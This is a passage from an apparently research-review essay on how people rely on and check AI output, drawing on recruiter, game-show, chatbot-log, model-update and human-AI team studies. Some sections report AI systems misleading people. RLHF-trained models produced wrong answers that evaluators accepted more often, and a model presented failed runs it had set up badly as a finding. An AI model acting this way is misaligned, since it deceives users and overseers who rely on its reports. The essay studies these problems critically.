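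Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic model would show a smaller dip, with accuracy following a J shape instead of a U. His model's assumption that checking always gives the right answer also produces his second result, that people who underestimate an AI never make worse decisions because of it. They only waste time on unnecessary checking. Nobody in the model checks and then wrongly overrules the AI, but many people did in Loconte and colleagues' lie-detection experiment.

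### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. He asked the recruiters to choose candidates on that ability alone, and paid them their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

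One group of recruiters worked without AI. A second had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, a third had one that was right about 85% of the time, and a fourth saw the true answers presented as an AI's recommendations. Dell'Acqua told each group with an AI how accurate it was, describing the perfect one as right in more than 99% of cases. Every recruiter judged 44 applications, and those with an AI judged the first four alone and the rest with its help. Recruiters learned the right answer after each of the first 12 applications but got no feedback on the other 32, which were the ones that counted towards the results.

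The table's figure for each AI is the average of the group without AI plus his estimated effect for that AI. The confidence score runs from 1 to 10 and gives more credit for correct decisions that recruiters felt sure about.

| AI | Followed its advice | Right decisions | Confidence score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
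| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters using the weaker AI did slightly better than those using the 85% accurate AI, as the theory allows. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap in the confidence score was at the edge of statistical significance, with p = 0.06 in one analysis and p = 0.05 in another that adjusted for experience and initial accuracy. The claim that better AI made recruiters worse therefore depends on their confidence as well as their choices.

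Both imperfect AIs raised recruiters' average accuracy compared with no AI, although only the 75% accurate AI's improvement was statistically significant. Popular accounts have overstated the harm from better AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The results don't show that high-quality AI was worse than no AI.

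The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than the other groups, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so "falling asleep" is a misleading name for this result. The weaker AI increased the time people spent, perhaps because they had to weigh up advice they didn't quite trust. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more information did not differ significantly between the groups.

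Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of each AI's errors the recruiters accepted, but the table allows a rough estimate. In 100 decisions, the 85% accurate AI makes 15 errors. Recruiters followed it 74 times and made 74.4 right decisions, so they must have accepted about seven of those errors. The same calculation for the 75% accurate AI gives about one accepted error out of 25. If these estimates were correct, the better AI would have greatly increased the number of accepted errors, and its users would have matched the other group's accuracy only because they rejected good advice less often.

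That estimate relies on the 53% figure, which is suspiciously low. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time and never looked at the weaker AI's advice would agree with it in about 61% of cases, if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Recruiters may sometimes have reacted against the AI's advice, or the figure may not measure simple agreement. Counting what recruiters did with each wrong recommendation would settle the matter.

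The perfect AI produced the largest loss. Its users could have scored 100% by copying it, and they had been told that it was almost never wrong, but they overruled it about 15% of the time. Recruiters with more hiring experience gained 10.9 percentage points from it, compared with 16.8 for the others. Contrary to the model, distrust did harm here. This group, the experiment's only evidence about AI above 95% accuracy, relied on the AI too little. Because the perfect AI made no errors, the results don't show how many errors these recruiters would have accepted.

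Collins also objects that Dell'Acqua changed more than the AI's accuracy. The instructions said that the 85% accurate AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% accurate AI had performed "well" and made "some". The different wording could have affected how hard recruiters worked. They had little chance to notice the difference in the AIs' accuracy themselves, since in eight practice applications the better AI would make about one error on average and the other about two. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy between the two groups of recruiters would not replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time.

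Collins also argues that the experiment compares the wrong things. On its own, the 85% accurate AI would have beaten its users by more than 10 percentage points, while the 75% accurate AI would have done about as well as its users. An employer who chose the weaker AI to keep recruiters alert would give up the much larger gain from letting the stronger AI decide alone. Collins concludes that simple prediction tasks like this one shouldn't involve recruiters at all. That wouldn't follow for a job in which people know something the AI doesn't, but this experiment gave recruiters little chance to show such knowledge.

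### Whether people know how accurate their AI is

A better AI can make people check less only if they believe it is better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were told the AI's accuracy as a percentage, and people in flight simulators could learn how reliable the automation was by watching the gauges for hours, but someone using a new chatbot may have little idea how often it is right.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 Americans transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Each participant read five transcripts and picked the honest contestant in each, then saw the picks of an AI system based on GPT-4 and could switch to them. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half of the participants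 learned the AI's score before deciding whether to switch, and the rest did not.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When people didn't know the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whether it was right 20% or 60% of the time. On average they expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five, whichever AI they had. Showing its accuracy made people rely less on the two weaker AIs but barely changed their reliance on the best one, because its 60% accuracy was about what they had expected.

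When the AI was 20% accurate and people weren't told so, their final answers were five percentage points less accurate than their first ones. Showing them the AI's accuracy prevented this loss. People with the 60% accurate AI gained about ten points whether or not they saw its accuracy. But they would have scored higher, at 60%, by copying all its answers, so even those who knew its accuracy relied on it too little.

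Each AI had its own set of transcripts, so the three accuracy levels are hard to compare. The 20% accurate AI's set was also harder for people, who got about 28% of it right on their own, compared with 41% and 37% for the other two sets. The comparison between hiding and showing the AI's accuracy is more trustworthy, because both groups read the same transcripts.

The experiment used AI that was far worse than current models on most tasks, and worse than guessing in one condition. Its finding about beliefs may hold true for longer than its percentages do. If people judge AI by a general impression, they may be slow to adjust how much they check when it improves. They may also stop checking on tasks where the AI is still weak because they have heard how good it is at others. An experiment that tells people exactly how accurate their AI is removes both problems, so its participants may judge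 when to rely on AI better than people in an ordinary workplace would.

### Where the measurements stop

Few of these experiments tested highly accurate AI, where evidence would be most useful. The imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment were right 75% and 85% of the time, and the best AI in the game-show experiment 60%. Gérard and Manzey's alarm system reached 98% accuracy, but only when it gave no alarm. Liu et al. and Wu et al. used AI that was always right, but didn't measure how closely people checked it.

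None of these studies compares how people review a language model's written work at 95%, 99% and 99.9% accuracy. The evidence suggests that people would check less at each higher level. Schuler's slopes suggest that reviewers would still accept fewer errors, while the visual search results suggest that they could accept more if they had been catching nearly all of them before. A straight line fitted to data from alarms that were often wrong can't show which would happen, because going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a move of less than one percentage point along that line but removes nine out of ten errors.

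Researchers could measure how much people check an AI's work without waiting for rare errors. Reading time, opened sources and repeated calculations show whether people are checking, and researchers can record them whether the AI is right or wrong. Dell'Acqua's clearest result, his timing data, came from every application, not only the ones his AI got wrong. Such records can't show whether a reviewer who checks would recognise an error.

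## Whether people can notice the errors that better AI still makes

Checking an AI's work prevents over-reliance only if the person checking can recognise the errors. Two equally accurate systems can therefore produce very different rates of over-reliance. Suppose a clerk uses a program to copy the totals from 1,000 invoices into a payment system, and it gets 50 wrong. She will notice nearly all 50 if the program leaves those totals blank. If it instead swaps two digits, turning $1,280 into $1,820, she will notice very few unless she goes back to the invoices, because both amounts look like ordinary bills.

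Errors that are hard to see are easier to catch when their location is predictable. If the program swaps digits only on the 100 handwritten invoices, the clerk can catch all 50 errors by comparing those invoices with the originals, which takes a tenth of the effort of checking all 1,000.

How a better program affects over-reliance depends on what happens to the errors that are easy to see. Suppose the old program leaves 40 totals blank and swaps digits in 10 others. A clerk checking the totals catches every blank but only one in ten of the swapped-digit errors, which look plausible. The table compares two possible upgrades.

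| Program | Accuracy | Blanks | Plausible wrong totals | Errors she accepts | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 40 | 10 | 9 | 18% |
| Reads all the former blanks correctly | 99% | 0 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Reads half the former blanks correctly and guesses the rest wrongly | 97% | 0 | 30 | 27 | 90% |

Either upgrade raises the over-reliance rate from 18% to 90%. After the first, she misses the same number of errors as before, and the rate rises only because the program no longer makes the errors she used to catch. After the second, she misses three times as many errors, although the program is more accurate. If people miss a larger share of a newer AI's errors, the number they miss rises only if some errors that used to be obvious have become hard to see, or if the AI makes new ones.

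### Failures that draw no complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users object when a chatbot fails them. They used WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat gave users free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and attempts to misuse the chatbot, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote nearly all the answers.

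Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models first tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus then used a summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, to label whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure was "visible" if the user corrected the AI, complained or repeated the request, and "invisible" if the user did none of these. A "mixed" conversation contained both kinds of failure.

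Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%.

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into types. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops before the user has what she needs. In a "silent mismatch", the AI answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and neither mentions it. In a "confidence trap", the AI gives wrong information with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Rarer types include answers that drift off the subject, conversations that go in circles and contradictions that the AI doesn't acknowledge. Only ten conversations fitted none of the specific types.

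The link between visible failures and subject matter was strongest in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that this is because code is easy to verify and many of the users are experts who are inclined to talk back. (Some defects in code are silent too, as with the 30-day refund formula.)

The 79% figure is the share of errors that users said nothing about, including errors they noticed. A user who sees that an answer is useless and closes the window has not accepted it, but her conversation still counts as an invisible failure. Potts and Sudhof think many walkaways happen because a failure made the user leave. The confidence trap is the only type whose definition matches over-reliance, and even for that type, Opus had to infer from the user's silence or next message that she believed the answer.

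Users objected to something in only 21% of the failed conversations. Why they stayed silent in the rest matters a great deal for a study of over-reliance. It hardly matters to a company that waits for complaints before fixing its chatbot, because the company would get no complaint about most failures either way.

Many of these users also had no real opportunity to object, because a complaint would have required a second message and in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how often users let a failure pass, but it may be too low, since users who notice a failure may be more likely to write a second message.

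### What the replay with newer models can show

Potts and Sudhof tested whether invisible failures would persist with models better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message conversations: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus then labelled all the answers, old and new. The original answers failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models' answers failed under 10% of the time. The great majority of the newer models' failures were still invisible, and the most common types were still the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Potts and Sudhof conclude that the pattern is not an artefact of outdated models.

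The fall in failures is good evidence of progress, but the finding that failures stayed invisible follows almost automatically from the design. Each replayed conversation consists of a user message from 2023 or 2024 and a reply generated in 2026. No user read the new replies, so the conversations can't contain corrections or complaints about them. Even if GPT-5.4 had given an obviously wrong answer, Opus would have had no user reaction to find.

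The stable mix of types is also weaker evidence than it looks. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that several types can hardly occur in a single exchange, since a conversation needs more than one turn to go in circles or recover from a mistake. That leaves mainly the three types that were already the most common. The "walkaway" label also means little here, because the person walked away from a different answer two years earlier.

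The labels in the replay may also be less reliable. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus could reliably find failures in the old conversations because it was far more capable than the models that wrote them. It didn't have that advantage in the replay, where it was judging its own answers and those of GPT-5.4, a model of the same class. If Opus gave a wrong answer because it had a fact wrong, it would probably miss the error when labelling that answer.

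If Opus found every failure in the old answers but only half of those in the new ones, the true failure rate would have fallen from 41.7% to somewhat under 20%, which is still a large improvement. Opus would have had to miss about three-quarters of the new failures for there to have been no progress. However, the failures it missed would tend to be the most convincing ones, so its labels are least trustworthy on the errors that people would also find hardest to notice.

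Agreement between models doesn't remove the doubt. Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the same failure label 94% of the time when both read the summary of tags, but 86% of the time when they read the conversations themselves. Some of the higher agreement is probably because the difficult judgements had already been made in the summary.

The starting figure of 41.7% is also lower than the main results suggest. If half of the failures in longer conversations were invisible, the published totals imply that at least 57% of the single-message conversations failed. Users reacted in 13,189 failed conversations, so at most twice that many longer conversations failed, which leaves about 36,000 failures among roughly 63,000 single-message conversations. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 2,000. Perhaps the replayed prompts were easier than the rest. All the models answered the same prompts, so the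 comparison between old and new still holds, but the exact rates may not apply to ordinary use. People may also ask more of today's chatbots than they did in 2023.

### How wrong answers became harder to predict and see

Research on older language models suggests that progress could turn obvious errors into hidden ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, got more answers right. But they still made some errors on problems that people found easy and expected them to solve, so users couldn't safely stop checking at any level of difficulty. Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often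 gave wrong answers that looked sensible, and people who checked the answers frequently overlooked the mistakes. The same thing happens in the invoice example when the program starts to guess the totals it used to leave blank.

People also draw the wrong conclusions from an AI's successes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations of an AI on one question after seeing its answer to another. They found that when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. For example, a user who sees an AI solve a hard physics problem may trust it with a simple-looking question about train times, which it may get wrong. If a weaker AI had failed the physics problem, she would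 not have asked it about the trains.

Training can also make errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Mitchell and colleagues fear a similar process with agents, in which developers mistake a tired user's approval for success.

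These results come from models no more capable than GPT-4, and a current model would pass many of the same tests. But the causes could persist, because people still have to guess from a few examples what an AI can do, and developers still have an incentive to produce answers that users like. These conditions may still make errors harder to notice, depending on the kinds of mistakes newer models make.

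Potts and Sudhof's replay gives some evidence on whether people can notice these errors, because the tags describe what was wrong with each answer even if no one complained. The table shows how many of the 2,000 answers received certain tags.

| Tag | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the conversation stalled | 167 | 8 |
| Drifted off topic | 74 | 0 |
| Went ahead without asking what the user meant | 790 | 434 |
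| Made an unstated assumption | 316 | 199 |
| Gave more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 |

Most people would notice an off-topic answer, and such answers disappeared. Unstated assumptions are harder to notice, because the user has to compare the answer with what she originally meant, and they fell by only 37%. The remaining faults therefore seem harder to notice on average, though there are fewer of them. This is closer to the harmless upgrade in the invoice example than to the harmful one. The extra length could make faults even harder to notice, because the user has more text to check.

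The table shows only some of the tags that changed most or persisted most, and the labels for the subtler faults are unreliable. Agreement between the labelling models on unstated assumptions was only 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If capable models can't agree on whether an answer contains an unstated assumption, a hurried user will probably struggle to tell too.

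### The faults of current models in real work

In more recent work, the research group Epoch AI gives models the tasks its own staff do and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement.

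Two of the failures show that some mistakes by current models can be easier to notice than others. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a graphic that it was unclear. Anyone who compared it with the simple chart made by Epoch's designer could see the problem. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

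The second mistake would be easy to accept because it is a wrong explanation of a correct number. The runs had failed, so a reader who checked the 22% against the data would find that it matched. To find the error, she would have to ask why the answers were missing and then look at how the AI had set up the experiment.

Hong and colleagues found these faults because they knew how the work should be done and graded it against a list of requirements. Their results show that experts can find a current model's mistakes when they look for them, but not how many an ordinary client would notice while reading a finished report.

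The problem persists in newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, describes a similar change in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He says the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. In one test he asked it to rebuild a very difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He checked the result himself and with other AIs and found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model gave confident readings that ignored what Auden had said about the poems. It could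 fix each problem in minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

Mollick's account covers one experienced user and a handful of projects, so we can't infer from it how common such faults are. He is also unsure whether some of them were errors, differences in taste, or results of his own failure to explain what he wanted. That uncertainty makes over-reliance harder to define as well as to detect. Readers notice at once when a website is dull, but they can't notice that a reading of a poem ignores the poet's own remarks unless they know those remarks exist.

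This evidence suggests that noticing the remaining errors increasingly depends on knowing the subject or seeing how the AI did the work. It doesn't show that people accept more errors now than in 2023. None of these studies measured how many of a current model's mistakes its ordinary users catch.

### What people learn from the errors they do see

Seeing an AI fail at something easy can also serve as a warning, since a person might reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people react this way. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

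Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them, so the bids show how much they were prepared to rely on it.

People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a small gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). However, an exploratory analysis found that people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

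Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to do more damage. They suggest that how clearly people can see the pattern of failures may matter more than whether the pattern resembles human ability. For example, people rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person.

Bids also depended only weakly on the tool's accuracy. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, and who wanted to maximize her average earnings, would have bid 45 cents after seeing one failure in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. Actual bids fell by six cents instead of 20. People who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would succeed only about half the time. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because they now had to write the descriptions themselves, and a bad description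 could make a good tool fail.

The experiment does not test whether people can notice errors, because the researchers showed participants every failure and then a summary. It also can't show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, because the main results average each person's bids over eight new tasks of varying difficulty. Someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams might sensibly have bid less on those and more on the hard ones, but her average would look the same as anyone else's.

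In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked a related question about errors that look reasonable to a person and errors that don't. In each of three experiments, 33 people watched sequences of ten images taken near railway tracks. Müller had added red highlights by hand to mark the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

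In the first experiment, a perfect AI scored 95.0 on average. When it missed someone who was hard to see, such as someone far away or partly hidden, its score fell to 66.2. When it missed someone in plain sight, its score fell to 53.9. Any miss that participants could see therefore lowered the score by nearly 29 points, and missing someone in plain sight lowered it by only about 12 more. The comparison is imperfect because people who were hard to see also tended to be further from the train and so in less danger.

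Danger had an even larger effect than plausibility. An AI that missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train scored 36.3, while one that missed a distant person away from the tracks scored 81.9. Müller had told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger, but they still seem to have judged it on whether it would prevent a collision.

These misses were also easy to find, because the original image appeared beside the highlighted one. The ratings describe how people judge errors they have seen, but they also suggest how hidden errors affect trust. If nobody had noticed the missed person, the AI would presumably have kept a score near 95. People would then trust an AI whose remaining mistakes are hard to see more than one that makes the same number of obvious mistakes.

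A smaller observation from the same study may matter more as AI improves. When the AI highlighted people too far away for participants to make out, some participants praised it for seeing better than they could. These highlights were correct, but ratings for perfect detection were just as high in a second experiment, in which participants had seen the AI highlight posters and safety vests by mistake. If people give an AI credit for output they can't check, they may do the same when the output is wrong.

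### When an update moves the errors

Someone who uses the same AI for long enough may learn where it fails, such as on handwritten invoices, but an update can make that knowledge outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate AI can make the person and the AI perform worse together if its new errors occur where the person had learned to trust it.

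One study tested whether people can notice an AI's errors by having them play a game in which they and an AI called Marvin decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the game work out the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would break even, and the only way to make money was to learn when Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, and players saw the result of each decision.

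Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better after the update. For others, the update added errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. They did worse than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule.

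A simplified calculation with the game's payments shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 objects, and the old Marvin fails on the 20 blue squares. A player who knows this accepts its other 80 answers and earns $3.20. The updated Marvin gets the blue squares right but fails on 15 red circles. If she still rejects its answers on blue squares and accepts the rest, she gains $2.60 from 65 right answers and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones, which leaves her with 20 cents. Once she has learned the new rule, she can accept 85 right answers and earn $3.40. Compared with the old Marvin, she therefore earns $3.00 less per 100 objects while she follows the old rule, and 20 cents more once she has learned the new one.

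Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training methods produce updates of the harmful kind. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better overall, but they kept only between 40% and 76% of the earlier models' correct answers, depending on the task and the type of model. The researchers' remedy was to add a penalty during training:

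**Training penalty = ordinary error penalty + λ × error penalty on cases the old model got right**

A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly. The developer could avoid some of them with little loss of accuracy, but raising λ further made the new model less accurate.

Their game used gains of five percentage points, but recent gains in AI have often been much larger. Their paper also describes a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. She has learned to trust it on elderly patients, but then an update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% while introducing errors on those patients. Suppose she has 1,000 patients, accepts every prediction about the elderly ones, and checks those about younger ones carefully enough to catch 80% of the errors.

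| Version of the AI | Errors | Patients affected | Errors the doctor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 95% accurate | 50 | Younger | 10 |
| New, 98% accurate | 20 | Younger | 4 |
| New, 98% accurate | 20 | Elderly | 20 |
| New, 99.5% accurate | 5 | Elderly | 5 |

If the 98% accurate version fails on elderly patients, she accepts twice as many errors as before, even though the AI makes fewer than half as many. The 99.5% accurate version is an improvement even if every error falls where she never looks. In general, a person can't accept more errors after an update if the new version makes fewer errors in total than they accepted from the old one. An update can therefore do little harm to someone who caught few of the old errors, but someone who had learned the old AI's weaknesses well needs a very large gain in accuracy to be sure of benefiting.

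The result also depends on people having learned the AI's error pattern. Bansal and colleagues designed Marvin's errors to be learnable and told players the outcome of every decision. In other experiments, they found that people learned less well when the rule was complicated or the errors were partly random. Users of a general chatbot may have only a vague impression of how good it is, like the participants in Bhattacharya and colleagues' game-show experiment, who expected about the same accuracy from every AI. If users never learned the chatbot's error pattern, an update can't mislead them about it, but they also miss the benefit of knowing it.

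More accurate AI gives people fewer chances to learn such a pattern. If the doctor sees 20 patients a week, the 95% accurate AI makes about four errors a month, and the 98% accurate AI makes fewer than two. Even if she finds out about every error, it could take her many months to see that most of them involve elderly patients. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Epoch's October report covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by November Epoch was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

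## What human judgment adds once AI is more accurate than people

A person who suspects that an AI is wrong still has to decide whose answer to use. Suppose a tax adviser disagrees with an AI about whether a client can deduct an expense. If the AI has been right in nearly all such disagreements, she will make fewer mistakes by accepting its answer every time, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

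The three views disagree about how common this situation is. If people's overrides do more harm than good once AI is better than they are, a high over-reliance rate may just be a by-product of a sensible habit of accepting the AI's answers. This fits the view that the findings come from weak AI and artificial tests. If people could still correct many of the AI's errors but don't, their over-reliance is a real loss that better AI won't fix. On the role-based view, people may contribute little by reviewing an AI's answers but more by doing a separate part of the work.

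### When overriding the AI helps

Suppose a person makes the final decision and never changes an answer that she and the AI agree on. The result then differs from the AI's only where she overrides it:

**Accuracy together − accuracy of AI alone = share of cases she rightly overrides − share of cases she wrongly overrides**

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves that when an AI is more accurate than a person on yes-or-no questions, the two together beat either alone if and only if the person's overrides of the AI are right more often than they are wrong.

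That condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. The table shows 1,000 yes-or-no questions answered by a person who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Person right, AI wrong | Person wrong, AI right | Share of disagreements in which the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 98% | 16 | 196 | 8% |

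If she always trusted herself over the 98% accurate AI, she would correct 16 errors and create 196. Even if she recognised half of the 16 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, she would lower overall accuracy if she also overrode the AI in more than eight of the 196 cases where it was right and she was wrong.

A person and an AI can do better together than the AI alone only if the person is right on some items where the AI is wrong, and someone can tell which items those are. This is easiest when the person knows a fact that the AI lacks. Campagner and colleagues call these "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict every week that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

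### How shared mistakes limit the gain

The table assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, but both may fail on the same hard questions. Researchers measure this with the error correlation, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Suppose the person and the AI are each right on 80% of 1,000 questions. If the correlation is 0, the person answers correctly 160 of the 200 questions the AI gets wrong, but only 32 if it is 0.8.

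Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derived a limit for any method that combines a person's answer with an AI's using only the two answers and how confident each party is. When the correlation between their errors is above a certain level, no such method can be more accurate than the better party alone. In their model, when mistakes overlap heavily, the two parties disagree mostly on cases where both have little evidence, so their confidence doesn't show who is right.

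Two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance can gain only if their error correlation is below a limit roughly equal to their accuracy, or about 0.55 if each is right 55% of the time. The limit falls as the number of possible answers grows, to about a third of that for ten options. The formula is exact only near chance, so it gives no usable number for a 98% accurate AI. The paper also says that nearly perfect partners need almost unrelated errors, but its simplified formula contradicts this by giving a limit that rises with accuracy. The general point that two parties can correct fewer of each other's mistakes when they share more of them doesn't depend on the formula.

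The limit also doesn't apply when a conversation leads to an answer neither party had at the start. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised their performance by 16 percentage points on average, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and users improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so there were more such questions than there would be now.

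### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

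One of the studies they included shows the difference clearly, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI on separate tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Another factor is that a person who is less accurate than the AI will be wrong in most of her disagreements with it, however well she judges each case.

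If this pattern holds, adding a person's judgment will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. But about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results this could be due to chance.

A later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and its October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The estimate shrank to −0.20 without outlying experiments. The two analyses' margins of error overlap, so they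 don't show that the loss has grown since 2024.

The newer result is good evidence that the loss wasn't limited to older kinds of AI. It provides little evidence about the newest models, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). They call that comparison exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the role-based view.

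### What went wrong when the AI was better

People can lose accuracy by accepting the AI's errors or by rejecting its correct answers, and the averages don't separate the two. Campagner and colleagues published counts that can, from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. An override here means that a clinician kept their original diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

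| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
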